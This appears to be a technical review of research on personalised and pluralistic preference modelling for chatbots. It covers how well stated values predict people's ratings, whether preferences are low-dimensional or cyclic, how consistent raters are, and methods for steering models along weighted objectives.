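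People largely agreed that chatbots should be factual and helpful, with average importance scores of 89 and 90 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a chatbot should reflect their own values, which had an average score of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. This suggests that many people did not want the link between their values and a chatbot's responses that researchers are looking for.

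After each conversation, participants rated how much each quality had influenced their choice. These ratings correlated only weakly with the priorities they had stated in the survey. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to say what they want in general terms, or may give the answer they think sounds good. A real concern for safety may also not show up in someone's choices, either because none of the responses is safe or because the person never raises a subject on which safety matters.

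Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared the stated priorities with 29,347 ratings from 1,396 PRISM participants. In simplified form, their model of person u's rating is

$$\text{rating} = \alpha + \sum_{k=1}^{7} (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{uk})\,x_k,$$

where α is a baseline for the conversation and x_k is how much of attribute k the response has. S_uk is the priority that person u gave to the attribute relative to the other six. β_k is the attribute's average effect on ratings, and γ_k is how much that effect grows with the person's priority. If people reward what they say they care about, γ_k should be positive.

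The answer depended on how the researchers measured the attributes. They first used simple measures of the text, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety. With these measures, the average γ was 0.09 rating points, indistinguishable from zero. But most of the measures were poor. For example, participants did not find responses with more cautionary phrases safer.

Chen and colleagues then scored each response by how other participants had perceived the chatbot that wrote it. The average γ rose to 0.93. It fell to −0.06 when they deliberately matched each priority with the wrong attribute, so a general liking for better chatbots doesn't fully explain the result. People who said creativity mattered to them gave somewhat higher ratings to chatbots that others found creative.

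This effect is too small to help much in predicting choices. It amounts to about one rating point for a one-standard-deviation difference in both priority and attribute, while the best and worst responses in a conversation were typically 52 points apart. A model of shared taste correctly predicted which of two responses a person rated higher in 65.8% of pairs. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of adding stated priorities, which changed accuracy by between −0.23 and +0.02 percentage points. A better model of shared taste, with no personal information, raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

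People's descriptions of their own values didn't predict their ratings either. Later in a conversation, participants rated two responses from the same chatbot, and the response whose embedding was closer to their self-description did not get a higher rating. This is a crude test, because a response can be about honesty without being the one someone who values honesty would want.

People's specific requests were more informative than their general priorities. Of the features Chen and colleagues measured, length had the largest average effect on ratings, at 5.56 points per standard deviation. This effect was smaller for people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. But including such feedback improved prediction accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points, partly because few people made explicit requests.

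Language models given people's profiles have not predicted their choices much better. In *Drift* (2025), GPT-4-turbo predicted PRISM participants' choices from their self-descriptions and stated preferences with about 57% accuracy. Some of that accuracy probably came from the model's general ability to judge responses rather than from the profiles.

*PRISM-X* brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years to talk to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One chatbot's prompt included the participant's demographics and, for some people, a summary of their stated preferences and past choices. Adding the summary made little difference. People preferred two chatbots whose parameters the researchers had adjusted using PRISM ratings, but adapting one of them to the individual was only marginally better than using everyone's ratings together. Some people's preferences may have changed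 in two years, which would make all personal information less useful.

### Value questionnaires and political views

PRISM's sliders are about chatbots, so they don't test Schwartz's values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave 47 Americans Schwartz's 40-question survey and then just over 100 dilemmas from Reddit posts about work, money and relationships. For each dilemma, participants chose one of four actions that language models had written to express different values. This resembles choosing between pieces of AI advice, though choosing an action is not quite the same as choosing an AI response.

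The importance of the ten values in the questionnaire correlated at 0.41 with how often people chose them. This figure appears to compare averages over all 47 people. If so, it rests on only ten pairs of numbers, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.30 to 0.83, and it doesn't show whether people who care more than others about tradition chose traditional actions more often. People's choices were also fairly noisy. When a dilemma was repeated in the same session, they gave the same answer 69% of the time.

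Huang and colleagues also gave the dilemmas to ten language models, which chose the ten values in almost identical proportions (correlations of 0.99 to 1.00). Correlations between individual people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98 across the questionnaire and the dilemmas. This supports Zhang and colleagues' finding that people vary more than models. But the contrast is exaggerated because most of the models answered 15,000 questions, so their profiles contain much less noise.

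Political views are another rough indicator of values. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the US and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the responses about 28% higher than liberals on sensitivity and 27% higher on emotional awareness, though these percentages probably refer to the odds of a higher rating, not points on the scale. Political views had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity, stereotyping or helpfulness. Helpfulness is probably the closest of the five to an overall preference, so people with different politics may describe a response differently and still agree on whether they would want it.

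### Schwartz's circle inside a language model

Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a structure like Schwartz's circle in language models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. They had a model answer thousands of real users' questions, and GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed a given value, such as benevolence. The researchers then subtracted one group's average activations from the other's to get a direction for the value, as Eldagla and colleagues did with embeddings. They did this once with the model answering normally and once with it instructed to prioritise the value, then extracted the direction the two results shared.

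In the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two principal components accounted for 72.5% of the variance among the ten directions, whereas they would account for about 22% if the directions were unrelated and of equal length. Values from the same broad group were close together, and the arrangement matched Schwartz's circle better than chance. When Han and colleagues added a value's original directions to the activations, the model expressed that value more, even in languages they had not used to find the directions.

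But this structure describes how the model represents values, not what its users prefer. The model learned from text in which people often discuss kindness to friends and concern for strangers in similar terms, so it represents benevolence and universalism similarly.

Let d_k be the model's direction for value k, and w_u the direction in the same space that person u prefers. Then w_u·d_k is how much the person wants responses to express that value. Han and colleagues estimated d_k without using anyone's choices between responses. The ten value directions would still form a circle even if all users had the same w_u and so differed along zero dimensions.

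The directions help explain why negatively correlated sampling works. A model whose ordinary answers are almost all secular can still represent tradition, so a prompt for diverse values can elicit answers that reflect it. Researchers could also use the directions to produce pairs of responses that differ mainly in one value. By having people choose between such pairs for all ten values, they could test whether preferences over AI responses also follow Schwartz's circle.

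## Could preferences be too high-dimensional to reduce?

Stated values, personal weights and lists of features all leave many of people's choices unexplained. One possible reason is that preferences have too many dimensions for any short list of axes to capture. It is easy to prove that a few axes can't represent every possible set of preferences, but much harder to show that real people's preferences need more than a few.

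### How many rankings a few axes allow

A person can rank four responses in 24 ways. If the responses differ on only one attribute, such as length, and the person either likes or dislikes length, only two rankings are possible, longest first or shortest first. With two attributes, the person can weight them in any proportion, which makes more rankings possible.

Cover (1967), in *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space*, worked out how many. His example was an art judge who ranks paintings by a weighted average of their attributes. If Q(n, d) is the number of possible rankings of n items with d attributes, then

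$$Q(n+1,d) = Q(n,d) + n\,Q(n,d-1), \qquad Q(2,d) = Q(n,1) = 2.$$

Each possible set of weights is a point in a d-dimensional space. For each pair of items, a boundary separates the weights that favour one item from those that favour the other. These boundaries cut the space into regions, one for each possible ranking. Adding an item to a set of n adds n boundaries, one for each existing item, and each new boundary splits Q(n, d − 1) regions in two. So with two attributes, three items have 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 possible rankings, and four items have 6 + 3 × 2 = 12.

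A weighted sum can't produce some rankings, whatever the weights. For example, a response that lies inside the triangle formed by three others can never come first or last. It can come first if people instead prefer the response closest to an ideal point, and Cover extended his argument to this case. The table gives the number of possible rankings of four responses under each rule, assuming the responses don't happen to line up.

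| Attributes | Weighted sum | Closest to an ideal point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 24 | 24 |

A weighted sum of attributes can produce every ranking of n responses only if there are at least n − 1 attributes. With five attributes, it can produce only about 3.5% of the 3.6 million possible rankings of ten responses.

In *Euclidean preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Laslier (2004) show that if each person ranks responses by their distance from an ideal point, and the responses have the same positions for everyone, the rankings of I people over A responses always fit in I or A − 1 dimensions, whichever is smaller. If nobody has ties, one fewer is sometimes enough, according to Thorburn, Polukarov and Ventre in *Error in the Euclidean Preference Model*. A hundred people who rank 20 responses could therefore need 19 dimensions.

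The hard cases include groups whose rankings follow the same loop from different starting points, such as ABC, BCA and CAB. If k people rank k responses this way, their rankings won't fit into k − 2 dimensions. Thorburn and colleagues proved that when there are few dimensions and many people and responses, almost all random sets of rankings can contain such a loop.

But these are random rankings, in which one person's taste has nothing to do with another's. Real raters agree with each other far more than that. The theorems also require a perfect fit, so a model fails if it gets a single pair wrong for a single person. A developer who wants to predict most choices can accept many such errors.

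The limit also matters less than it seems for any one prompt, because people seldom compare more than four responses. An embedding with 4,096 coordinates can produce every ranking of 4,097 responses, and a low-rank reward model with eight basis functions and unrestricted weights can produce every ranking of nine.

The real restriction is that a person's weights have to work for many prompts. If someone chooses between two responses to each of n prompts, the number of patterns of choices that K axes can produce is

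$$2\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\binom{n-1}{k}.$$

With 50 prompts, eight axes can produce about 200 million of the 1.1 quadrillion possible patterns of choices. Someone who chose at random would produce one of them about once in 5.5 million tries. Data could therefore easily contradict the claim that eight axes are enough, but a person who had no preferences and picked at random would contradict it too.

### Choices that form a cycle

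Suppose someone prefers A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is kinder. No single score can represent this, because A would have to score higher than itself. If the person makes each of these choices 70% of the time, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for each comparison.

A single score can also fit badly when preferences contain no cycle. Suppose someone chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two figures put A about one point above B and B about one point above C, so the model predicts 88% for A over C. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* separates such preferences into a part that fits a single ranking and a cyclic part. As the 2024 paper points out, preferences can have a cyclic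 part and still be transitive, meaning that they never form a cycle.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector instead of a score. In the simplest version, the vector has two numbers, v₁ and v₂, and

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(v_1(A)\,v_2(B) - v_2(A)\,v_1(B)\big).$$

If both vectors have length 1, the expression in brackets is the sine of the angle from A to B. A response therefore beats any other that is less than half a turn ahead of it. Placing A, B and C at 0, 120 and 240 degrees makes each beat the next with probability σ(0.87), or 70%, the same cycle as in the example. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which v₂ is 1 for every response, so the expression becomes v₁(A) − v₁(B), a difference in scores.

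With long enough vectors, the model can represent any pattern of preferences between pairs. The vectors never need more numbers than there are responses, rounded up to an even number. But two numbers per response are enough to represent a single cycle, so cycles are evidence against one dimension but don't imply that thousands are needed.

Zhang and colleagues built four small datasets in which the preferences formed cycles, and their model predicted every choice correctly. Bradley–Terry models predicted between 50% and 63% correctly, while the best possible ranking would get about 67%. But the researchers created these cycles artificially from GPT-4's ratings by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

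The General Preference Model also did better on RewardBench, where the average score rose from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small language model and from 90.6% to 91.9% with a larger one. These gains can't be evidence of cycles, because RewardBench's pairs of responses can't form a cycle. The extra numbers may simply have made the model easier to train.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a weakness in the two-number version. Suppose a fourth response beats all three in the cycle. It would have to be less than half a turn behind each of them, but they are spread around the whole circle. The General Preference Model needs at least four numbers to represent this, and larger cycles can need more. Huang and colleagues' solution is to add an ordinary score to the cyclic part:

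$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B) + c(A,B)\big),$$

where c is the General Preference Model's term. A good response can then win on its score, whatever happens among the others. With a small language model, this raised accuracy on the newer RewardBench 2 by about one percentage point.

### How consistent people produce a cycle

A group can have cyclic preferences even if every member is consistent. If three people rank three responses as ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This pattern is called a Condorcet cycle.

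*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proved that a reward model can represent a majority's preferences only if they contain no such cycle. It also proved that when at least three people rank responses at random, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. The paper's model allows some responses to be more popular than others, but it still assumes that each person's ranking is an independent random draw.

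A cycle is nearly certain because a large set of responses contains so many groups of three. If three people each rank three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 12 in 216, or about 6%. Twenty responses contain 1,140 groups of three, so at least one will almost always form a cycle. But the cycle may involve only responses that nobody likes much, which a chatbot has no reason to give. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore rules out a perfect reward model but doesn't measure how much an imperfect one loses.

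Condorcet cycles are a problem for the shared direction but not for personalised models, because each of the three people has a consistent score of their own. Two dimensions are enough to fit all three.

The same arithmetic can apply to one person's preferences if each criterion acts as a voter. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) looked for cycles among language models that took an exam in 57 subjects, comparing the models by majority vote among three measures, such as accuracy, speed and length. Each measure ranks the models consistently by itself, but the majority votes produced at least one cycle in 51 subjects. The count is high partly because the search covered every trio of models and every set of three measures from a list of six.

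### How common are cycles?

We can't answer this from the main datasets of human preferences over AI responses. PRISM's scores can't form a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), Community Alignment records only which of four responses someone liked best, and HUMAINE's participants compare only two chatbots at a time. To find a cycle, researchers would need one person to compare three responses in pairs.

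The 2026 analysis found cycles in language models' judgments on *LFQA-HP-1M*, a dataset of long answers to questions. They occurred in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Picking at random would produce cycles in 25% of cases.

Even a 15% rate of cycles could be noise. Suppose a judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with a 70% chance of choosing A over B and the same chance of choosing B over C. The chance of choosing A over C is then 84%, and the judge will produce a cycle in about 15% of cases. A rate of cycles is therefore weak evidence of real cycles in preference unless the judge repeats each comparison many times.

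In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models repeatedly choose between pairs of items, drawn from 50 in each of four tasks, including judging jokes and deciding whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. If a judge has a single score for each item plus independent noise, and A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, then A must beat C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every task. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

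Chawla and colleagues explain these results as a mixture of several consistent rankings, with the model using one of them for each answer. When they fitted the mixture to people's answers to the self-driving car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings was about 2.6, calculated from the mixture's weights in the same way as an effective rank. Because the answers came from many people, this could reflect disagreement between them. On this evidence, preferences that don't fit a single ranking can be described by a handful of rankings, though dilemmas about car crashes may be a poor guide to what people want from a chatbot.

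### Values that resist a common scale

Philosophers have a different reason to doubt that preferences reduce to a few axes, though it doesn't rule out a short list of values. Value pluralists such as Isaiah Berlin hold that there are several ultimate values, like liberty and equality, which can conflict and don't all derive from one master value. A pluralist could, for example, accept all ten values in Schwartz's theory as ultimate.

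Incommensurability is a stronger claim. Two options are incommensurable if neither is better and they aren't equally good. Joseph Raz and other philosophers test for this by slightly improving one option. Suppose a grieving person sees two responses, one comforting and one candid about how their father died, and prefers neither. Someone then slightly improves the wording of the comforting response. If the original two were equally good, the improved one should be better than the candid one. But the person may still have no preference.

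Two scores can represent this, although one can't. Suppose the comforting response scores 3 for comfort and 1 for candour, its improved version 3.2 and 1, and the candid response 1 and 3. If "better" means scoring at least as high on both and higher on one, the improved version is better than the original, but neither is better than the candid response. Incommensurability therefore requires more than one dimension, but doesn't by itself require many.

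One reply is that the two responses are nearly equal and the person can't detect such a small improvement. It is hard to tell from choices whether this is the reason or the person can't compare the responses at all. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an improvement of 0.1 points raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 52.5%, and it would take about 1,600 choices to distinguish those two rates reliably. A tie button doesn't help, because people can press it both when two responses are equally good and when they can't compare them.

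In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, argued that leaving out a single component of human values could ruin the future. For example, a powerful AI that had every human value except the desire for novelty might fill the future with one excellent experience, repeated forever.

The harm from omitting a component depends on how the components combine. Suppose a developer can divide ten units of effort between accuracy and kindness, and currently gives five to each. If the developer then optimizes for a reward model that measures only accuracy, all ten units will go to accuracy. If the value of a response is the sum of the two components, it stays at 10. If the value is their product, it falls from 25 to zero, because an accurate but cruel response is useless.

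The fragility argument also depends on how strongly training pushes the AI to raise its score. Developers usually penalise a chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour during training, which limits the damage from a missing component. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, replied to the argument in 2019 that a learned system can get a complicated target nearly right, as image generators do with human faces. Neither argument settles how many dimensions there are, since a value with only three components can be fragile if the reward model leaves one out. Fragility is better understood as a reason to keep an axis, such as safety, that explains little variance.

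In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to using preferences as the foundation of alignment. They reject the idea that an AI is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences as fully as possible, and with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences. They argue that people's preferences come from their values and reasons, which a record of choices leaves out. They propose that an AI should instead meet standards that suit its role, such as those of a good tutor or assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on.

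If they are right, counting the dimensions of choices measures the wrong thing. Two people may choose the same response for incompatible reasons, and data on their choices wouldn't show the difference. But their proposal still requires preference data, because someone has to judge whether a response meets the standard for a good tutor, and those judgements can vary along few dimensions or many.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that people form preferences partly by interacting with an AI, so a single measurement may misrepresent what they want in the longer term. If this is correct, the number of dimensions may depend on when and how researchers ask, which they can test by asking the same people again.

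### The 66% ceiling

Prolific's predictions of people's choices levelled off at 66% accuracy, which is the most concrete evidence that something is missing. The predictors used measurements such as length, structure, hedging and sycophancy, and a language model's ratings of quality. Adjusting the model, or leaving out the noisiest of the four specific ratings, changed the accuracy by at most half a point. Sentence embeddings alone reached only 59%, probably because they capture what a conversation was about better than how well it went.

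Prolific then made three more attempts:

- A language model read both conversations and picked a winner directly, which changed accuracy by about one point.
- Mixture models, which assume that people fall into a few hidden groups with different tastes, brought no improvement.
- A language model explained choices it had seen, and Prolific turned the explanations into new features, such as whether a response named its sources or committed to a recommendation. When a model scored these features without knowing who had won, adding them lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

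The failure of the new features is a reason to be cautious about explanations in general. A language model told which response won can always generate a plausible reason, which may have had nothing to do with the choice.

Most of the errors came from close comparisons. When one response clearly won, the measured difference in quality was more than twice as large as in close comparisons, and prediction was easy. People may decide close cases on qualities that Prolific didn't measure well, such as whether the advice suited their own situation. They may also have no firm preference and pick almost at random.

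Prolific thinks it is "probably not a coincidence" that 66% is so close to 65%, the share of variance that a single factor explains across its five ratings. If a rating is mostly one overall judgement, the argument goes, then a predictor can at best recover that judgement. But the two percentages are on different scales. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% and explains none of the variance. If a predictor and a person's underlying preference both follow a normal distribution and correlate at ρ, the predictor picks the right winner with probability

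$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

A predictor that explained 65% of the variance would have a ρ of 0.81 and be right 80% of the time. An accuracy of 66% corresponds to a ρ of 0.48, which explains only 23% of the variance. The factor analysis also measures how closely a person's five ratings agree with one another, and ratings that agree perfectly could still be impossible to predict from the conversation.

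### What happens when people choose again

Prolific has not yet had people repeat their choices, but the 2026 study *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did so on a small scale. Participants compared two answers to their own past questions, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. After three days, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

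With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the overall figure is about 57% to 79%, and the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. People could also answer "about the same" the second time, which seems to have counted as a change. Agreement would probably have been higher without that option.

A repeat rate of 68% doesn't mean that a model can be right at most 68% of the time. If p is the probability that a person chooses A on any given day, and the two choices are independent, the person makes the same choice twice with probability

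$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

If people make the same choice 68% of the time when they see a pair again, a perfect model would predict between 68% and 80% of their choices. It would reach 80% if people chose their favourite 80% of the time in every pair. It would reach only 68% if they were certain about 36% of pairs and tossed a coin for the rest.

The same reasoning gives a test for HUMAINE. If 66% is already the best possible accuracy, people should repeat their choices between 55% and 66% of the time. A repeat rate above 66% would mean Prolific's models are missing real preferences.

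*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found 683 cases in the PRISM dataset in which the same person had rated nearly identical prompts and responses twice. In 136 of them (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person rated the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54.

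Ghafouri and colleagues think these two people were inconsistent for different reasons. The first probably had no real opinion of a greeting, which survey researchers call a non-attitude. The second may have constructed a preference on the spot, seeing the answer as balanced one time and evasive the next. Non-attitudes add no dimensions to preferences, but constructed preferences may involve real dimensions whose weights change with what the person is thinking about.

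They sorted 44 changes of 15 points or more in the ratings of identical exchanges, and classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. The percentages cover only these changes, so they don't show how often people are inconsistent. Some of the changes may have been reasonable, because PRISM showed people up to four responses at once. The same greeting might deserve 100 next to three bad ones and 50 next to three better ones.

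Inconsistency doesn't always average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the other half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence of a systematic bias. But someone who gives nearly every prompt the maximum score will look very consistent, which could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm scores.

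Agreement also depends on how similar the options are. In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026), two random halves of a panel of listeners preferred the same artificial voice 81% of the time on a dataset with obvious audio flaws, but only 53% of the time on four good commercial systems. Chatbots are also becoming more alike, so a persistent ceiling on accuracy may partly reflect smaller differences between their responses.

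Studies that estimate a ceiling from a single round of ratings need particular care. *TASTE* (2026) had five designers judge each pair of AI-made designs and used the average share of votes for the winner, 74.1%, to estimate how well one rater predicts the panel. Each rater's own vote helps decide the winner, so even five people tossing coins would score 69%. The designers therefore agreed much less than 74.1% suggests.

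To separate unstable choices from lasting differences in taste, a study would need several people to each judge the same pairs more than once. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Judging with Confidence* that most datasets have too few raters per item even to estimate how divided people are. If such a study found that people repeat 80% of their choices, a perfect model would be right at least 80% of the time, and much of what HUMAINE's predictors miss would be real preference. That preference still wouldn't have to be high-dimensional, because one quality that is hard to measure from outside, such as whether advice fits a person's circumstances, could account for most of the gap between those predictors and a perfect model.

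## If a few axes suffice, how can a model be steered along them?

Ordinary training gives everyone the same chatbot, adjusted to one average preference. If people's preferences vary along only a few axes, a developer could instead build one model with a setting for each axis and choose the settings to suit each person. *One Model for All* (2026) calls this controllability and contrasts it with alignment to a fixed preference.

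### Steering and its two alternatives

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes steering from two other ways for a model to serve people who disagree. A steerable model takes an attribute, such as a value or a school of thought, along with the prompt and gives a response that faithfully reflects it. An "Overton pluralistic" model gives every reasonable answer, meaning any answer that has some evidence behind it or that a significant share of people would accept. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

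Suppose someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat. An Overton pluralistic model lays out the main positions. A distributionally pluralistic model answers yes 30% of the time if 30% of the population would. A steerable model can answer as a Buddhist or a utilitarian might, if the user wants that.

Serving an individual's tastes usually requires steering, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classes personalisation as a form of steering. A model that matches a population's preferences is useful for simulating a survey, but it would give a person who likes short answers a short one only as often as the population prefers them. A model can also list every reasonable answer, which suits contested questions but doesn't work for length, because a response can't be both short and long.

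Steerable alignment means building a model that people can adjust to the preferences of a given person or group. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) found that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them harder to steer towards subjective judgements. Models without that training are easier to steer but follow instructions poorly. Further training on more than 40 datasets, in which the model had to infer from examples what kind of answer to give, improved both steering and instruction following.

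### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

The settings are usually weights on named objectives. If r_m is the reward for objective m, and w_m is the weight that a user gives it, the total reward for response y to prompt x is

$$r(x,y,w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1.$$

This resembles a low-rank reward model, except that people choose the objectives in advance.

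Suppose four responses have these scores for helpfulness and harmlessness: A (10, 0), B (6, 6), C (0, 10) and D (5, 4). B beats D on both objectives, so there is no reason to choose D if these are the two that matter. The other three form the Pareto front, the set of responses where switching to another can raise one score only by lowering the other. With equal weights, B has the highest weighted average, 6. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.2 on harmlessness, A has the highest, 8.

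Weighted rewards can miss some compromises. If B scored (4, 4), it would still be on the front, because neither A nor C beats it on both objectives. But its weighted score would be 4 whatever the weights, and the better of A and C always scores at least 5, so no weighting would select B. A model that switched randomly between A and C would also average more than B, with 5 on both objectives, but it would never give a moderate response to a user who wanted one.

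The direct approach is to train a separate model for each set of weights. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this for eleven sets of weights on two objectives, which took 102 hours on one graphics processor. If the weights sum to 1 and vary in steps of 0.1, two objectives require 11 models, three require 66 and five require 1,001.

### Avoiding a separate model for every setting

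Developers can instead condition the model on attribute scores. They score each training response (say, 4 for helpfulness and 1 for verbosity), write the scores into the prompt, and train the model to reproduce the response. Users can then ask for the scores they want. SteerLM, from 2023, and the later Rewards-in-Context both work this way. Developers have to know the range of each score, and users may ask for a combination that was rare in the training data.

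Lee and colleagues' method, MAESTRO, puts weights in the prompt instead of scores. A prompt might begin "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Training then combines the harmlessness and helpfulness rewards for the model's response using the same weights. As training goes on, it focuses more on the weights that the model currently handles worst.

A developer can also interpolate between models. This involves training one model per objective, all from the same starting point, and averaging their parameters in the proportions the user wants:

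$$\theta(w) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, \theta_m.$$

Training separately for two objectives takes only two runs, but neither run tests whether the mixtures behave well. LambdaMix, from *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026), addresses this by training one adapter per objective together. An adapter is a small set of parameters added to an unchanged base model. At each step, the method picks a weight for each objective, mixes the adapters in those proportions, and generates several responses to a prompt. It scores each response on every objective and combines the scores using the same weights. It then adjusts the adapters to make the higher-scoring responses more likely.

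Finally, a developer can steer the responses without retraining the model. The model writes several candidates, a reward model scores them with the user's weights, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. Shenfeld and colleagues personalised a GPT-4 model this way for simulated users. However, every reply takes several times as much computation, and if the candidates are similar, choosing among them makes little difference. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) describes a related approach that scores the unfinished response at each step and uses the weighted scores to influence the next word.

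The reward model in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) doesn't need numerical weights either; it takes a few example comparisons instead. As the share of examples that favoured answering over refusing rose, the reward model got better at recognising when a chatbot should answer and worse at recognising when it should refuse.

### How far the settings move a model

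Karouzos and Aletras tested eleven settings, from all the weight on harmlessness to all of it on helpfulness. With Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's average helpfulness score varied by 1.93 points and its average harmlessness score by 1.98. When the weights were put in the prompt instead, the scores varied by only 0.30 and 0.38. Raising an objective's weight by one step lowered its average score in one of 20 cases with LambdaMix and in five of 20 with the prompt.

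The model seems to need training at each setting. Varying only the adapter mixture during training, or only the reward weights, shrank the range for helpfulness to between 0.12 and 0.14.

Gains on one axis can come with large losses on another. On maths problems with extra instructions about format, length or wording, shifting LambdaMix's weight from instruction-following to accuracy raised a larger model's accuracy from 47% to 95%, but reduced the share of instructions it followed from 98% to 75%.

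Lee and colleagues had much more success with weights in the prompt. MAESTRO needed nine GPU hours, compared with 102 for the eleven separate models, and it matched or beat them on conversational tasks. It also beat interpolation on most tasks. The two studies used different base models, and neither tested the other's method, so it isn't clear which is better. The weights used in training may explain part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues trained mostly on balanced weights, the model learned to trade helpfulness against harmlessness, but its range for humour and helpfulness collapsed.

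*MATO* (2026) found that prompting without any training gave high scores but poor control over the balance between helpfulness and humour. Trained methods gave smoother control but were more likely to exploit weaknesses in the reward models without improving the responses.

Steering that works well on average does not always work on individual responses. In one LambdaMix example, a user asked about manipulation techniques in marketing. As the weight on helpfulness rose from 0 to 0.5 to 1, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 and then rose to 7.8.

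These experiments also used only two or three objectives. They are good evidence that steering along a few axes is possible, but they don't show whether the same methods would work with ten.

### How many comparisons does it take to place someone?

Someone still has to find the right settings for each user. Suppose a system places people at one of five levels on each of K independent axes. There are 5^K possible positions, and a yes-or-no comparison can at best halve the number that remain. The number of comparisons, n, must therefore satisfy

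$$2^n \ge 5^K, \qquad n \ge K \log_2 5 \approx 2.3K.$$

Three axes require at least 7 comparisons and thirty require at least 70, even if every comparison splits the possibilities evenly and people always choose the response they prefer. If they choose the other response 20% of the time, each answer carries at most 0.28 bits of information instead of 1, and these minimums become 3.6 times as large.

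| Axes | Minimum with perfect answers | Approximate minimum with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 25 |
| 6 | 14 | 50 |
| 8 | 19 | 67 |
| 30 | 70 | 250 |

Personalised systems have typically used between 5 and 50 comparisons per person. Shenfeld and colleagues' method, PReF, used 15 to place each volunteer on eight axes, which it calls basis functions. Even perfect answers to 15 comparisons could distinguish fewer than four levels on each axis, so PReF located people only roughly.

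A rough estimate of where a user falls on the axes may be enough to steer a model. With simulated users, PReF's responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after the user had answered five questions, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. For each question, PReF picks the pair of responses about which its current estimate of the user is most uncertain, and 15 such questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones.

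Wang and colleagues, who trained reward models with more distinct basis functions, needed similar numbers of examples. They adjusted only the weights on a model's 20 functions to fit one preference at a time, such as humour or scientific rigour. Five examples raised accuracy by 14 points and 50 examples by 26 points, to 72%. With conventional, overlapping functions, 50 examples added only 10 points. But finding a single strong preference is easier than estimating where a real person falls on every axis. In a test of adaptation to individual users, the more distinct functions gained only 2.5 points.

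How often users have to make comparisons also matters. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), which studies AI-made interface designs, distinguishes methods that need a short set of comparisons at the start from those that need new ones for each request. UserAlign, from *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025), is the second kind. In one setting, its win rate rose from 52% with no comparisons to 85% with five and 96% with 21, though few people would answer 21 questions to get one reply. In another, it needed 49 comparisons to reach 95%.

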